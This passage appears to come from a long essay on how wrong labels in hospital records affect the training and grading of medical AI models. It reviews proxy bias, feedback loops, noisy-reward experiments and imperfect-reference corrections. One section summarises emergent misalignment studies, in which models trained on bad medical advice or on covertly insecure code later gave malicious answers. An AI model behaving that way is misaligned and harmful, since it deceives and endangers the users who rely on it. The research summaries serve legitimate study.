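X and Z both influence the decision D, and D can influence both Y\* and Y, sometimes in opposite directions. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' examples, a treatment programme improves patients' health but raises their medical costs. A model that used cost to measure medical need would count the improvement as a decline. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* that clinical risk models often predict costs or hospital stays instead of medical need.

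In diagnosis, the decision to test usually affects only whether the record lists the disease, not the disease itself. In the diagram, D then affects Y but not Y\*.

Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias in proxy labels, including measurement error, selective testing and the effects of treatment. Distinguishing them is useful because solving one can leave another in place. A perfect test for heart attacks would eliminate measurement error among tested patients, but it would provide no information about patients who were not tested.

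### A test order as a clue

Doctors' beliefs also shape the model's inputs. A troponin result gives information about the patient's heart, but the order alone shows that a doctor suspected a heart attack. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients whose counts were normal but whose blood was taken at unusual times. A doctor who orders a blood count in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient.

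Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used billing data from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals to find out how much a model can predict from doctors' actions alone. The data listed what the hospital did on the first day, such as two troponin tests and a chest X-ray, but no results. The models also received the patient's demographic details and some facts about the admission. The researchers compared these models with published ones that used full electronic records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The scores are AUCs, where 1 is perfect.

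| Outcome | Doctors' actions, without results | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The gaps are small, even though the billing models generally had less data. For a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m., they had half an hour of data, while the published models had 24 hours. The comparison is rough because the published models used data from different patients, at only two hospitals. Both sets of models also predict what will happen to a patient, not what disease the patient has. A doctor's orders may reveal even more about a diagnosis, since many tests are specific to the disease the doctor suspects.

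An invented example shows what happens when the orders are missing. An emergency department sees 1,000 patients, and doctors order troponin tests for 350 of them. Patients without a test can't receive a heart attack diagnosis. The share of positive tests is set much higher than in a real hospital to keep the numbers simple.

| Symptoms | Troponin test ordered | Patients | Recorded heart attacks |
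|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Yes | 250 | 180 |
| Typical | No | 50 | 0 |
| Atypical | Yes | 100 | 70 |
| Atypical | No | 600 | 0 |

How well a model trained with an agreement reward matches these records depends on what it receives:

| Model | Records matched | Recorded heart attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with symptoms and orders | 90% | 250 of 250 |
| Trained and used with orders only | 90% | 250 of 250 |
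| Trained and used with symptoms only | 81% | 180 of 250 |
| Trained with symptoms and orders, used before any order | 75% | 0 of 250 |

Once the model is given the test orders, the symptoms add nothing to its score. It predicts "heart attack" whenever a doctor has ordered the test. At the triage desk, where advice would be most useful, no doctor has ordered anything yet, so the model handles all 1,000 patients as if a doctor had decided not to test them. It therefore predicts no heart attacks and does worse than the model trained without the orders.

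Similar clues may have raised EHRMIND's accuracy, because its inputs were recorded conditions and procedures. For example, a recent pancreatic biopsy would be a strong clue that a cancer diagnosis might follow. Lin and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's accuracy came from such clues.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also see a use for models based on doctors' behaviour. Suppose one model estimates from a doctor's actions after a chest scan that the patient is at low risk, while another estimates from the scan itself that the risk is high. Either the second model is wrong about the scan or the doctor has overlooked something, so the case deserves another look.

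### When a model's advice enters the record

A model that relies on test orders can also change what doctors do. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test, gets a normal result and rules out the disease, while the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then depart from normal care to find out why. Any extra tests enter the record, and a later model may train on them.

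With selective testing, this kind of feedback can make a disease gradually disappear from the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blocked artery, and doctors test half of the group without knowing who is ill. They find 50 blockages. A model that counts untested patients as healthy then estimates the risk at 5%, half the true figure. If doctors respond by testing only a quarter of the group, they find 25 blockages, and the next model estimates 2.5%. Checking the first model against the new records would make its 5% estimate look too high, even though the true risk is 10%.

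Advice about the diagnosis itself can also turn a correct majority into a wrong one. Suppose doctors working alone would record 55 of 100 atypical strokes as strokes, enough for a model to learn the right answer. But the hospital uses a model from elsewhere that labels all these strokes benign, and a quarter of the doctors who would have written "stroke" follow its advice. The records then list about 41 of the 100 as strokes, and the hospital's next model learns to label them all benign too.

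Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) showed in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that a risk score can swing back and forth between two values when developers repeatedly retrain it on data that the previous score has influenced. For example, a first model might correctly give a group of patients a 40% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with preventive treatment that cuts the risk to 10%. The retrained model predicts 10%, doctors stop the treatment, and the risk returns to 40%.

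The scores may instead settle at a value that accounts for their own effect on treatment. Suppose doctors in the same example act more forcefully when the score is higher, so that a score of 40% leads them to cut the risk by 40% of its original value, and a score of 20% by 20%. Successive models then give scores of 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, approaching about 29%. That number correctly predicts what will happen if doctors respond to it as usual, but a doctor who took it as the risk without treatment would underestimate that risk, which is still 40%. Liley and colleagues also show that a model's actual performance may worsen even as the methods for fitting it improve.

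High accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines models that predict an outcome and guide treatment. If a model underestimates some patients' chance of surviving treatment, doctors may withhold it, and the resulting deaths will make the prediction look right. The paper also proves that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after deployment is no use for deciding on treatment. If 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome in both periods, acting on the prediction has not changed how often it occurs.

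When a model's advice determines which test results exist, it also distorts measurements of the model's accuracy. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated three models that advise doctors to skip a laboratory test when its result can be confidently predicted. If doctors always comply, the only results available for checking a model are those it couldn't confidently predict, so the model can look less accurate than it is. In practice doctors ignore some of the advice, but probably for reasons that the record doesn't fully capture, which makes it hard to correct for the missing results. The paper proposes partly randomizing which results become available. Analysts would then know the probability of seeing each result and could give more weight to the kinds that seldom appear.

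The problem remains unsolved in current practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a November 2026 review, notes that a warning may lead doctors to prevent the event that would have shown whether the warning was right. It describes a system by Coombs and colleagues that monitors AI models for medical images across several hospitals. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and the system compares them with the image models' predictions. The review cautions that these extracted labels can also be wrong. Comparing predictions with them may also overstate the image models' accuracy if radiologists see a model's prediction before writing their reports, because some of the agreement could come from radiologists following the model.

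## What happens when language models are rewarded for wrong answers

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels by training two copies of a model on the same cases and changing only the labels. Several teams ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly on mathematics problems, though one used medical cases. Some reported that models learned almost as well from wrong labels as from right ones, while others reported that models performed much worse.

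### A medical benchmark with wrong answers

In MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a patient's case and calculates one of 55 medical scores, such as stroke risk or depth of coma. The benchmark has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions. Lin and colleagues used it for EHRMIND's calculation task, the one that seemed "verifiable". The formulas are published, but the reference answers came largely from AI. GPT-3.5 matched patients to scores, GPT-4 picked out the relevant facts from each case, and a script applied the formula.

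Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found mistakes at every step. One question asked for a patient's anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The case gave no albumin level. GPT-4 used the haemoglobin level of 17.1 instead, and the script calculated

136 − 101 − 5 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

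An albumin level of 17.1 is physiologically impossible, but training on this label would reward a model for answering −2.75 rather than for pointing out that the value was missing. In another case, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale counted the same finding twice. In a third, the question called for a correction meant for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

In the first of the audit's three phases, Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each test label and the notes on how it had been derived, five times per label and with access to web search. In 279 cases (26.6%), at least four of the five runs found a clinically significant mistake. A physician checked seven of these cases and agreed every time.

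In the second phase, Gemini calculated each score from scratch without seeing the original label. Ye and colleagues kept a new label if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth came close. This gave them 887 new labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 cases Gemini concluded that the score could not be calculated. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

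In the third phase, physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases, one physician per case. The original label matched the physician's answer in 10 cases, and the new label matched it in 37.

Ye and colleagues regard 27% as a minimum, because Gemini gave conflicting answers across runs on the other 160 cases, which are probably hard. But the physicians agreed with the original label in a fifth of the disputed cases they saw. At that rate, about 229 of the 286 disputed labels, or 22% of the test set, would be wrong, plus any mistakes among the 160.

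Some questions also have no single right answer. A case may describe several weeks of illness without the question specifying which day to score. To convert a high dose of methadone to its morphine equivalent, older American guidance multiplies the dose by 12, while current guidance uses 4.7.

The wrong labels also affected published scores. In February 2026, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 cases when graded by the original labels. Ye and colleagues estimate that these scores understate the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. The understatement may be somewhat smaller, because the models could share some of Gemini's mistakes and get credit for them under the new labels. Ye and colleagues also tried to reproduce the scores that Anthropic published when it launched Claude for Healthcare, and concluded that Anthropic had probably used the original labels.

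### Two copies of one model

Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the same 4,593 cases in the same order. They used the original labels for one copy and the new labels for the other. A tenth of the reward was for giving an answer in a readable format, and the rest was for agreeing with the label, usually to within 5%.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
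|---|---|---|
| 50 cases labelled by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases, graded by the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Before training, both copies had scored 28% on the physicians' cases.

The experiment shows that wrong rewards can do damage, but how much is uncertain. The 13.5-point gap on the 50 cases amounts to about seven cases, and Ye and colleagues chose those 50 because the two sets of labels disagreed about them most. The 887 cases are more typical, but their labels came from the same process as the second copy's training labels. That copy could have gained points by learning Gemini's tendencies, such as which guideline it follows when several exist.

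The second copy could also learn when to answer "unknown". None of the original labels were "unknown", so the first copy was never rewarded for that answer. Because 7.4% of the new test labels are "unknown", this difference alone could account for up to 7.4 points of the gap on the 887 cases.

The second copy's advantage was only 0.2 to 1.9 points on two later versions of MedCalc-Bench that one of its creators had revised. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because a small model has limited ability to apply what it learned to other tests. But these tests also asked for medical scores, so part of the original gap may instead have come from learning Gemini's habits. The revised labels may also contain mistakes.

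None of this measures the effect of doctors' errors. The original labels came from GPT-4 and a set of scripts, and the new training labels came from Gemini. Doctors make different mistakes, and whether a wrong label does harm depends on the kind of mistake.

### Wrong labels that the model can guess

In supervised learning, every wrong label affects the model. An agreement reward reinforces a wrong label only if the model gives that answer in one of its attempts. Otherwise, the model learns nothing from the case.

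Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label *active* if the model has some chance of producing it and *inactive* if it has none. In practice this is a matter of degree. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight attempts matches the label is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

This is 83% when p is 20%, but only 8% when p is 1%.

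Gastroenteritis is a natural guess for a patient with appendicitis, so a record that wrongly lists it will often reinforce the model's mistake. If a clerk accidentally enters the code for a broken wrist, the model will almost never match it, so it learns little from the case. Rewarding agreement therefore filters out absurd labels but not plausible ones, and most misdiagnoses are plausible. When the only possible answers are yes and no, as in EHRMIND's disease predictions, the model can produce any wrong label, so the reward filters out almost no errors.

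Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of wrong label by training a model with 4 billion parameters on 800 mathematics problems. The wasted labels were strings the model was very unlikely to write, and the reinforced labels were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and on three science and general reasoning tests. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the others.

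| Share of labels wrong | Mathematics, wasted | Mathematics, reinforced | Other subjects, wasted | Other subjects, reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Wasted labels also did some harm, because they left the model with fewer useful problems to learn from. But training still made the model far better when 90% of labels were wasted, whereas it made the model worse when 90% were reinforced.

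Accuracy at first rose about as fast on the mislabelled problems as on the correctly labelled ones, but accuracy on the mislabelled problems later fell behind. Yang and colleagues explain that the same parameters handle both, so methods the model learns from correct labels also help it solve the mislabelled problems.

### Why training on wrong answers can raise a model's score

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model repeatedly on a single problem. The problem is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail, and the answer is the cube root of 2048, or about 12.7. They tried four labels for this problem and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

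| Label | Can the model guess it? | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | yes | 73.4% |
| 12.8 (slightly off) | yes | 74.8% |
| 4 (wrong) | yes | 57.0% |
| A large arbitrary number (wrong) | no | 64.4% |
| No training | | 36.0% |

The wrong label that the model could guess did more harm than the one it couldn't, as expected from the distinction between reinforced and wasted labels. Surprisingly, the model still performed much better after training with either wrong label than with no training.

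Most of that improvement came from learning the answer format rather than mathematics. The untrained model often repeated itself and failed to give a final answer in the required format. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it just for using the format, whether or not the answer was right, its score on MATH-500 rose to 65.0%, almost the same as with the label it couldn't guess. The harm should therefore be measured from 65% rather than 36%, and rewarding the answer 4 left the model about 8 points below that baseline.

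The same correction makes wrong labels look more harmful in larger training sets. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on 1,209 problems and randomly altered some of the answers, for instance by adding a small number or changing the sign. Average scores on six tests were 35.9% with the unaltered labels, 34.6% with 60% of them altered and 31.2% with 90% altered. The untrained model scored 17.6%, and rewarding the format alone raised this to 28.7%. The unaltered labels therefore added 7.2 points beyond the format reward. Altering 60% of the labels removed 1.3 of those points, and altering 90% removed 4.7.

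Losing so little when most labels are wrong is what the theory of random errors predicts for scattered mistakes like these.

### How wrong were the wrong labels?

Some researchers suggested that labels hardly need to be right. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics answers that were supposedly all wrong, and it performed within 5% of the same model trained on correct answers. They thought training had brought out reasoning the model had already learned.

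In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program marked correct answers wrong because they were written in a different form.

Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and removed all the "wrong" labels that matched one. They inspected a final sample of 100 by hand and found no errors in the filtering. They discarded 16.4% of the data, or about 2,500 problems. Leaving in that many correct labels could easily have made a difference, since Wang and colleagues had shown that training on a single well-chosen problem can improve a model almost as much as training on 1,209.

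When Zhu and Kang repeated the training with only wrong labels, the model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct labels, depending on the test. It did no better than a model rewarded only for the format. When it was given several attempts at each problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than before training.

The wrong labels in this experiment were answers that the same model had given earlier, so it could easily produce them again. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Because training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make, it did little to push the model toward other answers. In a hospital, a model that tended to make the same mistakes as the doctors would likewise match their recorded diagnoses from the start of training.

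Random labels did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. This seems to contradict the idea that labels the model can't guess have no effect on training. One possible explanation is that the model sometimes matches a random number by luck. If one of sixteen attempts matches the label, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9, so training strongly reinforces the faulty reasoning that led to it.

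The losses were much smaller at lower error rates. With 10% of labels wrong, the model scored about 1.5 points lower than with correct labels. That error rate is the closest in the experiment to the estimated 8.4% of hospital deaths that involve a major diagnostic error, but results from mathematics may not carry over to medicine.

### Models and subjects differ

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found that models can learn when some labels are wrong, though how well depends on the model and the subject. They replaced some correct answers with each model's own most frequent wrong answer, so that every wrong label was an answer the model could give. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, but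 Llama models in the same subjects, and Qwen models on puzzles about graphs, did worse once half the labels were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had already learned. The Qwen models had been trained on a lot of mathematics, but graph puzzles are rare in ordinary training text. On mathematics, Llama matched wrong labels nearly as quickly as right ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Even when its answers were correct, its written reasoning often did not support them. After further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked examples of reasoning, a Llama model could learn even with 70% of labels wrong.

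These results are compatible with those of Zhu and Kang. A model can keep most of its gains over the untrained version and still perform worse than it would have with correct labels. Also, with 70% of the labels wrong, about 600 of the 2,048 problems Rahman and colleagues used still had correct answers, whereas Zhu and Kang had removed as many correct answers as they could find.

A model pretrained on many medical textbooks may keep diagnosing common diseases correctly despite training on wrong labels, but learn the wrong labels for rare diseases, as Qwen did with graph puzzles. That would be unfortunate, because positive labels tend to be least reliable for rare diseases.

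In mathematics, the same methods solve many different problems, so correct labels reinforce one another in training, while wrong answers usually come from unrelated slips. Doctors' systematic errors can also reinforce one another, because the same mistake recurs in similar patients. Some of the mistakes in MedCalc-Bench are systematic too, since a faulty script makes the same error for every patient whose score it calculates. The experiments in mathematics therefore probably understate the harm systematic errors would do in medicine.

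### Errors made by people

Zhu and Kang also studied real mistakes people had made. BIRD is a dataset of plain-English questions, each paired with a database query meant to answer it. The human annotators who wrote the queries sometimes misread an ambiguous question or misunderstood the data. The resulting queries, like misdiagnoses, can look reasonable and still be wrong.

Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples and corrected errors in 372 of them, or 62%. One author proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They then trained five models on the original version of the examples and on the corrected one, and tested them on a separate set of questions that others had already corrected.

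All five models did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse with the original labels. They had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, far more than the models in the other experiments, so being larger did not prevent the drop.

This experiment is the closest to training on doctors' errors, because it used plausible mistakes that people made in good faith. But its 62% error rate is far above most estimates of diagnostic error, and 600 examples are few compared with a hospital's records.

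### From wrong health advice to bad behaviour elsewhere

In these experiments, wrong labels lowered accuracy. Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the training data, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used supervised learning to train open models on bad medical advice. Some of the models then gave harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time.

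*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, describes the same effect after training on wrong answers about health and several other subjects. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a model for wrong answers. When the researchers mixed wrong answers with correct ones, the misbehaviour appeared once 25% to 75% of the answers were wrong, depending on the subject.

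Most hospital records are probably more accurate than that, but the labels for a single disease may not be. An estimated 60% of the recorded pneumonia diagnoses in Chan and colleagues' X-ray study were wrong, so a model trained only on those patients could get more wrong labels than right ones.

The apparent intention behind the wrong answers may matter more than their number. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code with security flaws without telling the user, and it began to give malicious answers on other subjects. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was just as flawed.

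A doctor can reasonably mistake early appendicitis for gastroenteritis, and the error shows no ill will. Training a model on such mistakes therefore seems unlikely to make it malicious and cause broad misbehaviour, but none of these three studies tested doctors' mistakes. The risk may be higher when a model trains on written arguments for a diagnosis that it could recognise as wrong, as may have happened in EHRMIND's warm-up.

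## Why a model better than the record gets a lower score

Researchers usually test a diagnostic model on the same kind of record they trained it on. They hold back some patients from training, have the model diagnose them, and count how often it agrees with the diagnosis on file. When that diagnosis is wrong, a model that diagnoses the patient correctly loses a point, even if it learned none of the doctors' mistakes in training.

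### What a perfect model scores

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had a stroke, and is right with probability a. The record is wrong with probability e. Assume for now that the two sets of errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to err on a mislabelled patient than on any other. The model and the record agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement, which is one minus Angluin and Laird's disagreement rate, is

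a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 15% of records are wrong, a perfect model scores 85%. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 81.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 78%. These scores are too low and too close together, but they are in the right order. Each percentage point of true accuracy adds 0.7 points to the score, or 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of records that are wrong.

A less accurate model can get a higher score if it shares the record's errors. Suppose 15% of recorded diagnoses are wrong, and a model copies half of those errors but diagnoses everyone else correctly. It misdiagnoses 7.5% of patients, so its true accuracy is 92.5%. It also matches 92.5% of the records, because it agrees with the 85% that are correct and repeats the errors in another 7.5%. A model that diagnosed every patient correctly would match only 85%.

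| Model (15% of records wrong) | True accuracy | Agreement with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 90% | 78% |
| Copies half of the record's errors | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Copies all of the record's errors | 85% | 100% |

If a model's only mistakes are those it copies from the record, each one raises its agreement score by as much as it lowers its accuracy. A developer who trains several such models and keeps the one with the highest score will therefore keep the least accurate one.

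The same problem distorts comparisons with doctors. If a doctor diagnoses 85% of patients correctly and shares half of the record's errors, the doctor repeats the record's mistake for 7.5% of patients and errs on another 7.5% whose record is correct. The doctor therefore agrees with the record on 85% of patients. The perfect model also scores 85%, so a study that used these records as its answer key would report that the AI had only matched the doctor.

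When there are many possible diagnoses, two independent mistakes rarely match, so the second term of the formula is close to zero. A perfect model still scores 1 − e.

### Correcting for an imperfect reference test

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI, because they often have to judge a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. They describe a test by its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease who test negative. If the record is the reference test, its sensitivity is 1 − ρ₊ and its specificity is 1 − ρ₋.

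When both error rates are known and the errors are independent among patients with the same true condition, some algebra recovers the model's true sensitivity. Let π be the share of patients with the disease. The share whom both the model and the record call positive is

π × sensitivity × (1 − ρ₊) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × ρ₋

Subtracting ρ₋ times the share whom the model calls positive removes the unknown specificity and leaves π × sensitivity × (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). The share whom the record calls positive, minus ρ₋, equals π × (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). Dividing the first result by the second gives

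sensitivity = [P(both positive) − ρ₋ P(model positive)] / [P(record positive) − ρ₋]

The formula for specificity has the same shape:

specificity = [P(both negative) − ρ₊ P(model negative)] / [P(record negative) − ρ₊]

Corrections of this kind go back to Gart and Buck and to Staquet and colleagues. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) used simulations to compare Staquet's method with one it attributes to Brenner. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* rederives the formulas and says that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues may have misread Brenner's equations.

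The hospital with 1,000 patients from the discussion of error rates shows the correction at work. There, 100 patients had the disease and the record listed 100.5, 82.5 of them correctly, with a false-diagnosis rate of 2%. A perfect model flags exactly the 100 patients with the disease. Graded against the record, its sensitivity is 82.5 / 100.5, or 82%. The correction gives

(0.0825 − 0.02 × 0.1) / (0.1005 − 0.02) = 1

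which is the right answer, 100%.

A worse model that learned from the doctors finds only 70 of the 100 patients, because it misses everyone the doctors missed and 12.5 more. It also repeats 9 of the doctors' 18 false diagnoses and adds none of its own. It flags 79 patients, all of whom the record lists, so its sensitivity against the record is 79%. The correction raises this to 96%, which is further from the true figure of 70%. The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of the doctors', so it counts the model as having found patients whom both missed.

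### When nobody knows the error rates

A hospital rarely knows ρ₊ and ρ₋ for its own records. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests together, without any reference that is always right. Their method is a *latent-class* model, in which the true condition is a hidden variable that the analyst infers from the pattern of results. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies the method to blood tests in cattle, lists its three assumptions:

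- the disease is more common in one population than in the other;
- each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations;
- the tests err independently of each other among subjects with the same true condition.

In population i, where a share π_i has the disease, the probability that both tests are positive is then

Se₁Se₂π_i + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − π_i)

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Similar expressions hold for the other three combinations of results. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, each population supplies three independent numbers. One population is too few, because there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share with the disease. A second population brings three more numbers and only one more unknown, its own share with the disease. That makes six equations for six unknowns.

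The two tests could be a doctor's diagnosis and a model's, and the two populations could be the patients of a city hospital and a rural one. The second assumption is doubtful, since doctors may recognise a disease better if they see it often. The third fails for a model trained to agree with doctors. If the model reproduced every recorded diagnosis, the two tests would never disagree, and the equations would give both an error rate of zero.

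Even a model that never trained on doctors' diagnoses would share some of their errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that tests often measure the same thing, or all detect severe disease more easily than mild disease. A faint stroke, for example, is hard for both a doctor and a model to detect. Analysts can account for shared errors in their equations, but only if they know which tests share them.

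The harm from wrongly assuming that tests err independently depends on how much their errors overlap. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that this assumption biased the estimates, but that they were still much better than estimates made by treating an imperfect test as perfect. That finding may not apply to a model trained to imitate the record, because the simulations covered ordinary diagnostic tests, which are not designed to imitate one another.

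### X-rays on which radiologists disagree

Another approach is to ask several experts about each patient and see where they agree. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from the probability p that an expert gives the answer most of their colleagues would give. If the majority answer is the answer key, a typical expert's expected score is p. With p = 0.6, the chance that the expert matches the key on at least 80 of 100 questions is about 1 in 60,000. With p = 0.9, it is 99%.

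When agreement is low, good and bad performers also get similar scores. On questions where p is 0.6, an expert scores 60% on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Elangovan and colleagues demonstrated this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently checked each X-ray for 12 kinds of finding, and their majority vote was the answer key. Three other radiologists and several AI models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, read the same X-rays and received F1 scores, the measure that DiagAgent's reward uses for tests.

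For an enlarged heart, the radiologists scored 0.68 over all films and Gemini 3 scored 0.66, but the radiologists led by 0.35 on films where all five people who set the answer key agreed. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists scored 0.98 when the five agreed, more than 0.22 above both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. When the five split three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at about 0.76, so the models appeared to be better. Elangovan and colleagues therefore advise reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80%.

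A second demonstration, on about 200,000 German mammograms, is weaker. The dataset had no additional doctors to test, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by drawing at random from the labels used to make the answer key. Where a third opinion had settled a disagreement between two doctors, the simulated doctor was right 67% of the time, which is the rate expected from drawing one of three labels when two of them match.

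Splitting the results by how much the doctors agree handles random errors better than systematic ones. If five radiologists all miss the same subtle fracture, their answer is treated as highly certain, and a model that spots the fracture loses a point in the part of the test that looks most trustworthy. Films that all the radiologists agree on are also likely to be the easy ones, so performance on them is weaker evidence of how a model handles difficult patients. The method also needs several opinions per patient, which hospital records seldom contain.

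### Grading models on hospital codes

Researchers still grade models on hospital records. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) tested how well language models could diagnose patients using data from 1,000 hospital stays in MIMIC-IV. The answer key was the list of billing codes, about 14 per patient. The best model, Gemini 2.5, named 97.4% of the recorded diagnoses that counted toward the score (its hit rate).

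The scoring rules explain much of that figure, which seems to rule out a ceiling. A second language model judged whether each recorded diagnosis could be inferred from the data, and the study dropped those that could not. This probably removed some wrong codes, along with correct ones that depended on missing information, such as an electrocardiogram. A closely related disease also counted as a hit if the two could not be distinguished from the data. One instruction was to suggest "as many potential diagnoses as possible", and wrong suggestions did not lower the score. Only a limit on the length of the answer restricted the number of suggestions.

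Sarvari and Al-fagih reasonably ignored false positives, because not every condition a patient has ends up on the bill. But this means a model's hit rate doesn't improve when it finds a disease the doctors missed. If the doctors recorded a plausible disease that the patient did not have, a model that correctly leaves it out scores a miss, while one that lists both the right and the wrong disease scores a hit. The 97.4% measures how well a model can reconstruct a hospital's codes. The paper treats these codes as the "true diagnoses", even though it opens with the harm done by diagnostic errors.

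### MAI-DxO and the published cases

Errors in the answer key only slightly lower the score of a model that is worse than the doctors, because most of its disagreements with the record are its own mistakes. The errors matter more as models become more accurate than doctors, and some models are now much more accurate. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system it also presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system simulates a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask, order tests and revise their hypotheses as results arrive.

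MAI-DxO gave the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The answers to the difficult cases are unusually reliable. They come from a teaching exercise at Massachusetts General Hospital. Mass General's *History of the MGH Case Records* describes how a guest physician reasons aloud from the patient's history and early test results, and a member of the pathology service then presents the confirmed diagnosis with the evidence for it. At one early conference, a student asked Richard Cabot, who had made the exercise part of medical training, whether he had considered rheumatic pneumonia.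 Cabot said he had never thought of it. The autopsy proved the student right, but a grader using Cabot's diagnosis as the answer key would have marked the student wrong.

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) calls the answers to these cases "definitive, pathology-confirmed". That is a little too strong for recent cases. According to the Russell Museum (2025), biopsies often replaced autopsies, and laboratory and genetic tests, scans and cultures were later used as well. Still, the answers rest on evidence beyond the first doctor's opinion, so few of the 304 are likely to be wrong, and the 83% needs little correction. However, few ordinary patients have such puzzling cases.

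The reference diagnoses for the emergency cases are less certain. These cases come from MIMIC, the database that supplied DiagAgent's labels. The benchmark's public page, *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the cases as similar in form to discharge summaries and mentions no separate confirmation of the diagnoses.

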